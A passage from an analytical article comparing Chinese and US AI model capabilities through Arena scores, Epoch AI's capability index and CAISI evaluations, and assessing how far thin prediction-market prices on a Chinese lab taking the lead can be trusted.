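Unequal access to Arena data is a more lasting concern. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models received 30% between them. That puts Chinese labs at a disadvantage, because they publish the weights of most of their best models. In one experiment, the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts in the style of Arena's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected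 that an AI judge, not human voters, had scored the answers.

If the experiment's result holds on the real leaderboard, Arena somewhat exaggerates the lead of the big US labs. US models also lead on tests that don't use votes, so Arena can't have created that lead.

### Models that nobody can vote on

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so Arena didn't rank it, and it didn't affect the contracts. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimates that Mythos would score about 161 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos starting on 24 February, when the best public model scored 156. The frontier usually takes about four months to gain five points, so the public rankings may have understated the US lead by that much.

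Chinese labs may also have better models that they haven't released. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, called this "quite possible" in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. A contract based on Arena can only show who has released the best model.

### Measuring the lag in months

To calculate the ECI, Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on each benchmark depends on the model's capability and on two properties of the benchmark:

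expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ, which Arena's formula also uses, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Epoch AI finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known results together, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. GPT-5, from August 2025, has a score of 150.

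Epoch AI calculates the lag on a given day by taking the best Chinese model released by that day and finding the last date when the best US model was no better. It treats scores within a point of each other as equal. Calculated this way, the lag averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025. The longest lag, 14 months, ran from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to May 2024, when a Chinese model first reached its level.

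The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs the tests itself. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, including two whose tasks are not public. Its formula is similar to Epoch AI's, but it works with single tasks instead of whole benchmarks:

probability of solving a task = σ(capability − difficulty)

CAISI (2026) converts the results to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

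DeepSeek's own results had put V4 Pro level with US models that were only two months old. CAISI's figure deserves more trust, because CAISI committed to a set of benchmarks in advance, while DeepSeek chose which results to publish. The technology site The Decoder suspects CAISI of a political agenda, and points out that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap where CAISI sees a widening one. For V4 Pro itself, though, Epoch AI's ECI score is consistent with CAISI's figure, at 149 points, one less than GPT-5.

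CAISI and Epoch AI differ more on which Chinese model was best. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable it had evaluated, but Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, has an ECI score of 151. By Epoch's method, it was only five months behind.

### Why Stanford's gap looks smaller

In Stanford's 2026 report, the best US model leads the best Chinese model by 54 points in Arena score, which means voters would choose the US model in about 58% of votes that pick a winner. Someone comparing single answers would find the two models nearly equal, so "largely closed" is a fair description of the gap that person would notice.

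First place on a leaderboard is a poor guide to how long the gap would take to close. The top score on Arena rose 24 points in eight months, from 1,503 in March 2026 to 1,527 in November. At that pace, a 54-point gain would take a year and a half. The comparison is rough because Arena changed how it counts votes during that period, but it shows that a small difference in votes can take a long time to make up.

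Percentage gaps have a similar problem. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%. But the size of the gap depends heavily on the test. On one of CAISI's mathematics benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, a gap of 3%. On a private programming benchmark, they scored 44% and 78%, so DeepSeek's score was 44% lower than GPT-5.5's. When both models approach full marks, the percentage gap shrinks even if the lag in months stays the same.

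### What later measurements found

| Source | Chinese model | Released | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average from 2023 to 2025 | Best at each date | – | 7 months |
| DeepSeek's own tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 2 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | About 6 months |
| scaling01, using the Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
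| scaling01, using the ECI | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

The GLM-5.2 figure comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched a US model from February that was only four months older than it.

The two figures for Kimi K3 differ because the indexes give weight to different skills. According to scaling01, tasks for AI agents and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is good at programming. The ECI gives less weight to a strength in one area. In tests that the British and US government institutes ran together, K3 did much worse at finding ways to exploit software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

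Even within one index, the size of the gap depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months and eight points since January 2026. At the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, gaining eight points would take about seven months.

These later results don't show that the lag has disappeared, and it can grow again between releases. By Epoch AI's method, K3 was 4.4 months behind when it came out. By 1 September no Chinese model had beaten K3 on the index, so the lag had risen to almost six months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months, blaming export controls, China's still-developing chips and a crackdown on distillation.

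### Four months behind and never first

Suppose that the best US model gains 14 ECI points a year, and that Chinese labs reach every US level exactly four months later:

| Month | Best US model | Best Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150.0 | 145.3 |
| 4 | 154.7 | 150.0 |
| 8 | 159.3 | 154.7 |
| 12 | 164.0 | 159.3 |

The Chinese labs improve as fast as the US labs and match each of their models within months, but they never lead. If the lag were one month, they would be only 1.2 points behind but would still never lead. A contract on a Chinese lab taking first place would be worthless in both cases, so readers can't infer the length of the lag from its price.

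Models improve in jumps, so a follower could take the lead if the leader goes longer than the lag without improving. That has not happened so far. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, but that the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted only a little over three months. Chinese labs were always at least four months behind between 2023 and 2025, and during GPT-4's lead they needed 14 months to catch up. Even a well-timed release would have to beat the US model, because neither year-end contract pays out for a tie with a US lab.

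To rank first, a Chinese lab would therefore need to make an unusually large jump or find an improvement that US labs had missed. A low price means that traders don't expect this by the deadline, but Chinese labs could still be very close.

### If US labs stopped

It would also be a mistake to read the price as a forecast of what would happen if US labs paused. The contract covers every possible future, and in most of them US labs carry on:

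P(Chinese lead) = P(US stop) × P(lead if US labs stop) + P(no stop) × P(lead if they don't)

Suppose traders see a 2% chance of a long US stop and a 5% chance of a Chinese lead without one. The contract would be worth 6.9 cents if a stop made a Chinese lead certain, and 4.9 cents if a stop made it impossible. Opinions about the effect of a stop can therefore change the price by at most two cents, which is less than the difference between Kalshi and Polymarket in mid-June.

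The lag is a better starting point, but it measures how long ago US labs were where Chinese labs are now. Chinese labs may need much longer than that to reach today's best US model, which requires a separate forecast. scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese ECI scores and found that it would reach Mythos Preview's level around 7 March 2027. That is 11 months after Anthropic announced the model, more than twice K3's lag.

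A stop by US labs might also slow Chinese labs, which would have no new US models to imitate or train on. If the stop came from an agreement between the two governments, it would presumably hold back both sides. And if US labs stopped releasing models but kept training them, a Chinese lab could take first place on Arena while still being behind.

### Forecasts of a capability level

Some forecasters have asked about capability directly. In summer 2026, the forecasting group Sentinel gave a 73% chance (range 65% to 80%) that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on the ECI by March 2027, which Sentinel described as the level of Claude Fable 5. In mid-June, Polymarket traders had put the chance of a Chinese model ranking first by December at 6% to 7%. The deadlines are a few months apart, but the forecasts differ mainly because Sentinel's target is a fixed score, while ranking first requires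 beating US models that keep improving.

Sentinel had made a related forecast in April that an open model at the level of Mythos would arrive around 15 December 2026, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028. A reader asked whether Sentinel had since become less optimistic about Chinese labs. The forecaster Nuño Sempere replied that the two forecasts seemed consistent, and the reader then noted that a 73% chance by March fits with roughly even odds by December. Sempere's main doubt was whether China could get enough chips to stay on trend.

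No Chinese model had reached 160 by 1 September 2026. In Epoch AI's table from that day, Kimi K3 was the highest-scoring Chinese model, at 157.3, and the upper end of its 90% interval was 159.7. Alibaba and DeepSeek had released new models in August, but they scored lower than K3.

Even so, the 73% forecast looks slightly low. The best Chinese score had risen nine points between late January and mid-July, and a Chinese lab needed fewer than three more points in the seven and a half months from K3's release to the start of March. Unless the chip shortage was about to get much worse, 80% or 85% would have been reasonable.

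A Yes would mean slightly less than "Fable-level" suggests. Epoch AI recalculates its scores as new results come in, and Fable 5 rose from about 160 in July to 162.5 in September. A Chinese model could therefore pass the threshold Sentinel based on Fable 5 and still be more than two points behind Fable 5 itself. It could be much further behind in particular skills. In CAISI's evaluation, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 scored 21% on a test of building software exploits, a far wider gap than on the science and mathematics tests.

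## How informative prices are when few people trade

Polymarket's December contract put the chance of a Chinese lead at 8% in mid-May 2026 and at 6% to 7% in mid-June. Very few people traded it. The market opened on 2 April, according to BetaPoly, a demonstration site that copies Polymarket's data. By 13 June, 195 traders had made 895 trades worth about $25,000, an average of $28 each. Of the 25 latest entries in Struct's list of trades, 14 were for less than $10 and the largest was for $164.

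### Spread and depth

The bid-ask spread is the gap between the highest price buyers are offering and the lowest price sellers are asking. On 18 May Orrery recorded a price of 8 cents and a spread of 2 cents, so anyone trading at once could probably buy at 9 cents and sell at 7. Someone who bought and immediately sold at those prices would have lost 22% of their money. A trader who put the chance between 7% and 9% had no reason to trade at either price, so the displayed 8% could have stood for any estimate in that range.

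Market depth is the amount of money needed to move a price by a given number of points. On about 11 June, one trader sold 1,827 Yes contracts for $121, an average of 6.6 cents each. Around the same time, Struct shows other traders buying about 1,550 contracts at 7 cents and 200 at 6 cents. The sale seems to have filled all the bids at 7 cents and then some at 6. If so, a single $121 order lowered the implied probability by a seventh.

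Sites that track Polymarket also publish a liquidity figure, which was $11,200 for this contract in May and $8,155 in June. This figure overstates how well the price is protected from being moved by small trades, because it counts standing orders across the whole order book, including those far from the current price.

On 3 June ClearMarket listed the contract at 12%, with $22 traded in the previous 24 hours. Ten days later it was at 6% to 7%, with only about $3,000 traded in between. Kalshi's contract was also at 12% in early June, so traders may have had some reason for the higher price. But when the price can roughly halve while only $3,000 is traded, a move of a few points is weak evidence that anything has changed at the AI labs.

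A displayed price can move without a trade. Orrery's *Will Z.ai have the #2 AI model at the end of July* shows a price of 1 cent in mid-June, down 18.4 points in a week and 2.1 points in 24 hours when nobody traded. Sites often display the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask, so one cancelled order can shift the price.

Total volume is a poor guide to depth because it counts past trades, which don't absorb new orders. Polymarket's June 2026 contract had more than ten times the volume of the December one but only about twice the liquidity. Most of the June contract's trading had already happened by early June, when Accrue recorded $18,000 of liquidity and only $72 of trading in 24 hours.

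Prices in thin markets can also contradict each other. On 18 May, when the contract on any Chinese company was at 8 cents, Orrery's *Will DeepSeek have a #1 AI model by December 31, 2026?* listed DeepSeek alone at 10 cents, on a lifetime volume of $322. DeepSeek can't be more likely to lead than all Chinese companies together, unless its contract had looser rules, for instance on ties. If the rules were the same, a trader buying at these midpoint prices could have paid 90 cents for No on DeepSeek and 8 cents for Yes on any Chinese company, and received at least $1 for the pair. With a spread of 2 cents on each contract, the pair would have cost the full dollar, and the contradiction could have lasted until December without anyone being able to profit from it.

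### What a bet on No pays

On 17 May, with 228 days to go, Polymarket's *中国公司会在12月31日之前拥有最好的人工智能模型吗?*, the Chinese-language page for the December contract, gave a chance of 8%. A No contract at the matching price of 92 cents would pay $1 if no Chinese model took the lead:

gain if No wins = (1 − 0.92) / 0.92 ≈ 8.7%

gain per year = 8.7% × 365 / 228 ≈ 14%

A return of 14% a year looks generous, but the buyer gets it only if No wins and loses everything otherwise. The return a trader should expect depends on how likely they think a Chinese lead is:

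| Trader's estimate of Yes | Expected gain on No at 92 cents | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.6% | 12.2% |
| 3% | 5.4% | 8.7% |
| 5% | 3.3% | 5.2% |
| 6% | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| 8% | 0% | 0% |

Someone who could earn 4% a year elsewhere would gain by buying No at 92 cents only if they thought the chance of Yes was below 5.7%. The 2-cent spread raised the cost of No to about 93 cents, which lowered that limit to 4.7%. If every trader had believed the chance was 5%, none would have had a financial reason to push the price of Yes below 8 cents.

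The lost interest can't explain a bigger gap than that, because a trader who thought the chance was 1% could still expect to earn much more from No than from a savings account. A likelier explanation is that the profit in dollars was too small to interest most skilled traders. Somebody who managed to buy $500 of No at 92 cents would have made at most $43, after waiting more than seven months and checking how the contract treated ties and style control.

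Platforms can reduce this problem by paying interest on money in open positions. Kalshi began doing so in 2024, at about 4% a year. Polymarket has paid a similar rate on selected long-running markets, which may not have included the Chinese contract. In late April and mid-June, Yes cost two to four points more on Kalshi than on Polymarket. It should have cost less on Kalshi if lost interest were the main reason for high prices, which suggests that other factors mattered more.

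A price that is too low is much easier to correct. A trader who put the chance of a Chinese lead at 20% could have bought Yes at 9 cents and expected to more than double their money, while tying up only $9 per 100 contracts. The May price is therefore decent evidence that nobody with money to spare had a strong reason to expect a Chinese lead. It is much weaker evidence that the chance was 8% rather than 4%.

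### Low prices and distant deadlines

Research on other contracts suggests that 8% was probably too high. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) analysed trades in more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts. Prices were informative and became more accurate as the closing date approached. But cheap contracts won far less often than their buyers needed to break even after fees, while expensive ones earned small profits, a pattern known as the favourite-longshot bias. In a summary of the paper, Whelan says that contracts below 10 cents brought very large average losses. Since mid-May, all the 2026 prices for a Chinese lead on Polymarket have been in that range, except the 12% in early June.

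Fees contribute to those losses. In *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, Whelan shows in a theoretical model that fees create a form of this bias even if the price equals the true probability. Under Kalshi's 2022 formula, the fee on a contract priced at 8 cents is about half a cent on either side. That is 6.4% of the stake for a buyer of Yes, but only 0.6% for a buyer of No, who pays 92 cents. So even at a fair price, someone who bets on a Chinese lab at 8 cents loses a larger share of the stake on average than someone who bets against it.

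Distant deadlines add to the bias. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, modeled traders who care how long their money is tied up. In the model, likely events are underpriced and unlikely ones overpriced when the outcome is far off. They confirmed this with a large set of real transaction prices, which were reasonably well calibrated near the outcome and significantly biased long before it.

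The most detailed recent figures come from Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, who used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. Le fits a line between prices and what happened afterwards, after converting both to log odds:

logit(true probability) = a + b × logit(price), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

If a is 0 and b is 1, prices equal probabilities. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, so an 8% event is really less likely than 8%. On Kalshi, the average b rose from 0.99 in the last hour before closing to 1.32 more than a month before. With a set to 0, an 8% price at that distance becomes:

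logit(0.08) × 1.32 = −2.44 × 1.32 ≈ −3.22, which is a probability of about 3.8%

So the average correction would have halved the mid-May estimate, but b varies a great deal with the subject. For contracts more than a month from closing, it was 1.74 in sports and 1.73 in politics, which would turn 8% into 1.4%. In entertainment it was 0.96, which would turn 8% into almost 9%. Le has no separate category for technology, and nobody knows whether traders treat an AI leaderboard more like an election or the Oscars. Le also attributes about half of the variation in b to estimation noise, and the evidence for the correction's direction is much stronger than the evidence for its size.

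Le left out prices below 5 cents and above 95, so these figures don't apply to the cheapest contracts. Kalshi's minimum price is 1 cent, plus a fee, so even a trader who gave a company a 1% chance would not bid. The lack of bids for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu that 商傳媒 noted in the year-end coding market therefore doesn't show whether traders gave them a 1% chance or a 0.1% chance.

### Do busier markets predict better?

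Tetlock (2008), in *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency*, tested whether busy markets are more accurate than quiet ones, using data from TradeSports, an exchange where people bet on sports and financial outcomes. More liquidity did not bring prices closer to the outcomes, and it was sometimes associated with larger errors.

Tetlock's explanation is that much of the liquidity comes from people who leave standing offers without realising that others know more than they do. When news arrives, better-informed traders accept the old offers, and the price can't fully adjust until those offers are gone. In Tetlock's data, standing offers accepted while important information was coming out lost money on average. The contracts were all short-term, though, so the study can't show whether liquidity helps a market that stays open for nine months.

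Direct evidence also supports small markets. Christiansen (2007) ran a series of them in the summer of 2006 and reported in *Prediction Markets* that they were very well calibrated as long as enough people took part. More than half of the traders rarely traded. The markets were especially good at small probabilities, which is surprising given how badly low-priced contracts do on Kalshi. They may have done better because they ran for a single summer, so nobody had to wait long for their money.

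Studies of the 2024 US elections give mixed evidence on whether prices are less accurate when trading is thin. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) reports that Clinton and Huang compared more than 2,500 markets. Polymarket, which had the most volume, was right in 67% of its markets and Kalshi in 78%. PredictIt did better than both, despite having far less volume and stricter limits on individual stakes.

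That comparison counts a market as right if it leaned towards the actual outcome. By this measure, prices of 4%, 8% and 40% count as equally right if the event doesn't happen. A platform may also score better because it lists easier questions. The study gives a reason not to rank platforms by volume, but it doesn't show whether an 8% price should have been 4%.

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) used Brier scores, which account for how confident a price is. In the state-by-state presidential race, Polymarket scored between 0.08 and 0.25 and Kalshi between 0.09 and 0.28. Polymarket did better in all seven states, and both exchanges beat the models based on opinion polls. Kalshi's markets on individual House districts were less accurate. The study attributes this to low volume, which left too little money to be made from correcting a wrong price.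 Those markets were also open for only six days, so traders had little time to find the errors.

Large trades aren't necessarily well informed either. In Kalshi's political markets, Le found that prices in trades of more than 100 contracts were further from the true probabilities than those in single-contract trades (b was 1.74 for the large trades and 1.19 for the single-contract ones). The pattern did not appear reliably on Polymarket, and trade size made little difference in the other five subjects on Kalshi.

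Polymarket's Chinese contract had 895 trades by mid-June, which isn't unusually few. The median Kalshi market in Le's data had 47 trades, and the Polymarket median across sports, politics and crypto was 390. The studies of low prices and distant deadlines are therefore based largely on markets with fewer trades than this one. The long wait and the low price are better-documented reasons to distrust the 8% than the small number of traders.

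Most studies leave out the thinnest markets. Le excluded any with fewer than 10 trades. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* dropped those that lasted less than a week or had fewer than three traders, which removed about a third of all resolved markets. Findings that Manifold is well calibrated are therefore weak evidence that prices are reliable in a market like the one on 10²⁵-FLOP training runs in China, which had five traders.

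### How long a mistaken trade lasts

In theory, other traders should quickly reverse a trade that isn't based on information. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested this in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, using 817 Manifold markets between December 2023 and April 2024. In each market, they chose at random whether to buy Yes until the price rose by 5 points, buy No until it fell by 5 points, or do nothing.

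Such moves are cheap on Manifold. A program there holds a stock of Yes and No shares, and the price follows from the stock:

price of Yes = n / (n + y)

When someone spends x mana on Yes, the program adds x Yes shares and x No shares to its stock, then gives the buyer enough Yes shares to bring the product of the two share counts back to its old value. If it starts with 100 of each, the price is 50%. A purchase of 10.55 mana then leaves 110.55 No shares and about 90.45 Yes shares, which raises the price to 55%. With a stock ten times as large, the same move would cost ten times as much. Rasooly and Rozzi skipped markets where moving the price by 5 points would have cost more than 200 mana, then worth $2.

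Immediately after the bets, average prices in the Yes and No groups were 10 points apart. The gap was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, so other traders had undone less than half of the effect by then.

Prices recovered more in markets with more traders. Within a week, they went back 17% of the way in markets with fewer traders than the median, compared with 33% in the others. In the busiest quarter of markets, which averaged 56 traders, they went back 37%. Prices recovered by 47% in markets on questions that Metaculus also asked, compared with 23% in the rest, presumably because traders could check the price against another forecast. Fewer than one market in ten had a matching Metaculus question, so that difference could be due to chance.

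The price of Polymarket's Chinese contract should be harder to distort than prices in most of these markets, because the contract had 195 traders by mid-June, Kalshi sold a similar one, and anyone could check how far behind the Chinese models were on Arena. A jump of 5 points would also stand out much more at a price of 8% than at 50%. But the experiment matters even if nobody has tried to manipulate the contract, because its bets were random and so had the same effect as honest mistakes. If an enthusiast buys Yes after a good week for DeepSeek, part of the price rise may remain a month later.

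Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment with real money when Manifold briefly offered markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars. They moved prices in 110 markets by 4 points each, at an average cost of $15.72. Prices recovered somewhat faster than in the main experiment, but a clear gap remained throughout the six days for which they had data on every market. They suspect that a shock of the same size could last longer in a very large market, where it would cost more to reverse. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) reached a milder conclusion from a computer simulation in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*. A rich trader with a mistaken view moved prices only temporarily, though the effect lasted longer when the other traders copied one another or learned slowly.

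Wash trading is another form of manipulation, in which people trade with themselves or partners to create activity. Researchers at Columbia University looked for groups of Polymarket accounts that traded almost entirely with one another. They estimated that such trades averaged 25% of all buying and selling over three years (Fortune, 2025) and peaked at nearly 60% of volume in December 2024. They did not suggest that Polymarket itself was responsible.

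Wash trades needn't distort a price, because the same people are on both sides, but they make volume a worse measure of how many people have thought about a question. Polymarket's first contract on a Chinese model, which ran to the end of March 2025 and drew $78,000, was open while wash trading was common. Nobody has shown that wash trading affected that contract or the later ones, but it is another reason not to treat larger volume as proof of a better forecast.

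### Play money

Several of the forecasts about Chinese labs come from Manifold, where traders can't win cash. There is little evidence that this makes prices worse. Rasooly and Rozzi cite a 2004 study by Servan-Schreiber and colleagues, which concluded that a motivated and knowledgeable community mattered more than money. They also cite a comparison of forecasts for the 2022 US midterm elections in which Manifold beat the real-money markets, and another in which Manifold's Brier scores were slightly worse than Metaculus's.

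Mana had some value at the time because users could convert it into donations to charity. When Manifold announced in April 2024 that it would cut the exchange rate by 90%, the number of donations to the most popular fund rose more than a hundredfold in a week. Traders clearly cared what their mana could buy, so good results from those years may not carry over to a currency that buys less.

Play-money and real-money markets gave Chinese labs similar odds when both were available, though their questions differed slightly. In December 2025, traders on Manifold, a play-money market, gave Chinese labs a 1% to 2% chance of having the best model at the end of the year. On Kalshi, a real-money market, a contract on a Chinese model ranking first cost 2 to 3 cents.

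### Scoring the resolved questions

Four of the resolved questions about Chinese labs have a clear result and a published final forecast, and they are the fairest ones to score together (lower Brier scores are better):

| Question | Final forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab in China before 2026 | 83% | Yes | 0.029 |
| Frontier Chinese model before 2027 | 81% | Yes | 0.036 |
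| Chinese model in Arena's top three within 12 months | 30% | Yes | 0.490 |
| Chinese model above all of OpenAI's, end of March 2025 | 26.1% | No | 0.068 |

The mean score is 0.16, and the 30% forecast accounts for nearly four fifths of it. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. A forecaster who knew in advance that three of the four would resolve Yes, and so answered 75% each time, would have scored 0.19. The crowds did slightly better than both.

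A mean score of 0.16 is also about what these four forecasts would be expected to get if they were well calibrated. If an event has probability p, a forecaster who says p should expect a score of p × (1 − p). That averages 0.17 across the four forecasts, slightly worse than the actual result. The score therefore gives no sign that the forecasters were badly calibrated, even though the top-three forecast looks poor on its own.

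But four questions are too few to show that they were well calibrated either. Without DeepSeek-R1, the top-three question would have resolved No and scored 0.09, and the mean would have fallen to 0.06, turning a mediocre record into an excellent one.

The questions also overlap, so the effective sample is smaller than four. Both Metaculus questions that resolved Yes depended on Chinese labs passing a compute threshold, so a forecaster who was right about one was likely to be right about the other. R1 settled the top-three question and then influenced the forecasts for March 2025.

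Its three Yes results are partly due to timing. A question about whether something will happen before 2027 can resolve Yes at any time, but it can normally resolve No only at the deadline, so an earlier count will overstate the share of Yes results. For example, the Metaculus question on a Chinese frontier model trained mainly on Chinese chips has been open since January 2024, but a No wouldn't be counted until the end of this year.

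Adding more questions makes the record look better without showing much more skill:

| Question | Forecast or price | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab in a non-democracy before 2026 | 85% | Yes | 0.023 |
| Chinese frontier model trained on US cloud computers before 2025 | 15% | No | 0.023 |
| Kalshi, Chinese model first in 2025 (price on 17 December) | 3% | No | 0.001 |
| Polymarket, Chinese model first by 30 June 2026 (price on 18 May) | 2% | No | 0.0004 |

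With these included, the mean over eight questions falls to 0.08. The first one isn't specifically about China. The prices of 2% and 3% date from 43 days and two weeks before the deadlines, when the Chinese models were clearly behind, so those forecasts were easy to make. A fair comparison of crowds would score each one at the same distance from the deadline, or average its forecasts over the whole life of the question, as some forecasting platforms do.

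A final forecast can also be out of date, as RAND's forecast on the top three and Metaculus' forecast for March 2025 partly were. The Brier score counts both as what the forecasters believed on the last day.

There are also too few scored contracts to settle whether the cheap ones are overpriced. Suppose that contracts on Chinese labs cost 8 cents but win only 4% of the time. It would take about 180 independent contracts at that price for the shortfall in wins to be twice the usual random variation. Polymarket and Kalshi have offered only a handful of contracts on a Chinese model ranking first, and most of those covered overlapping periods and the same few labs.
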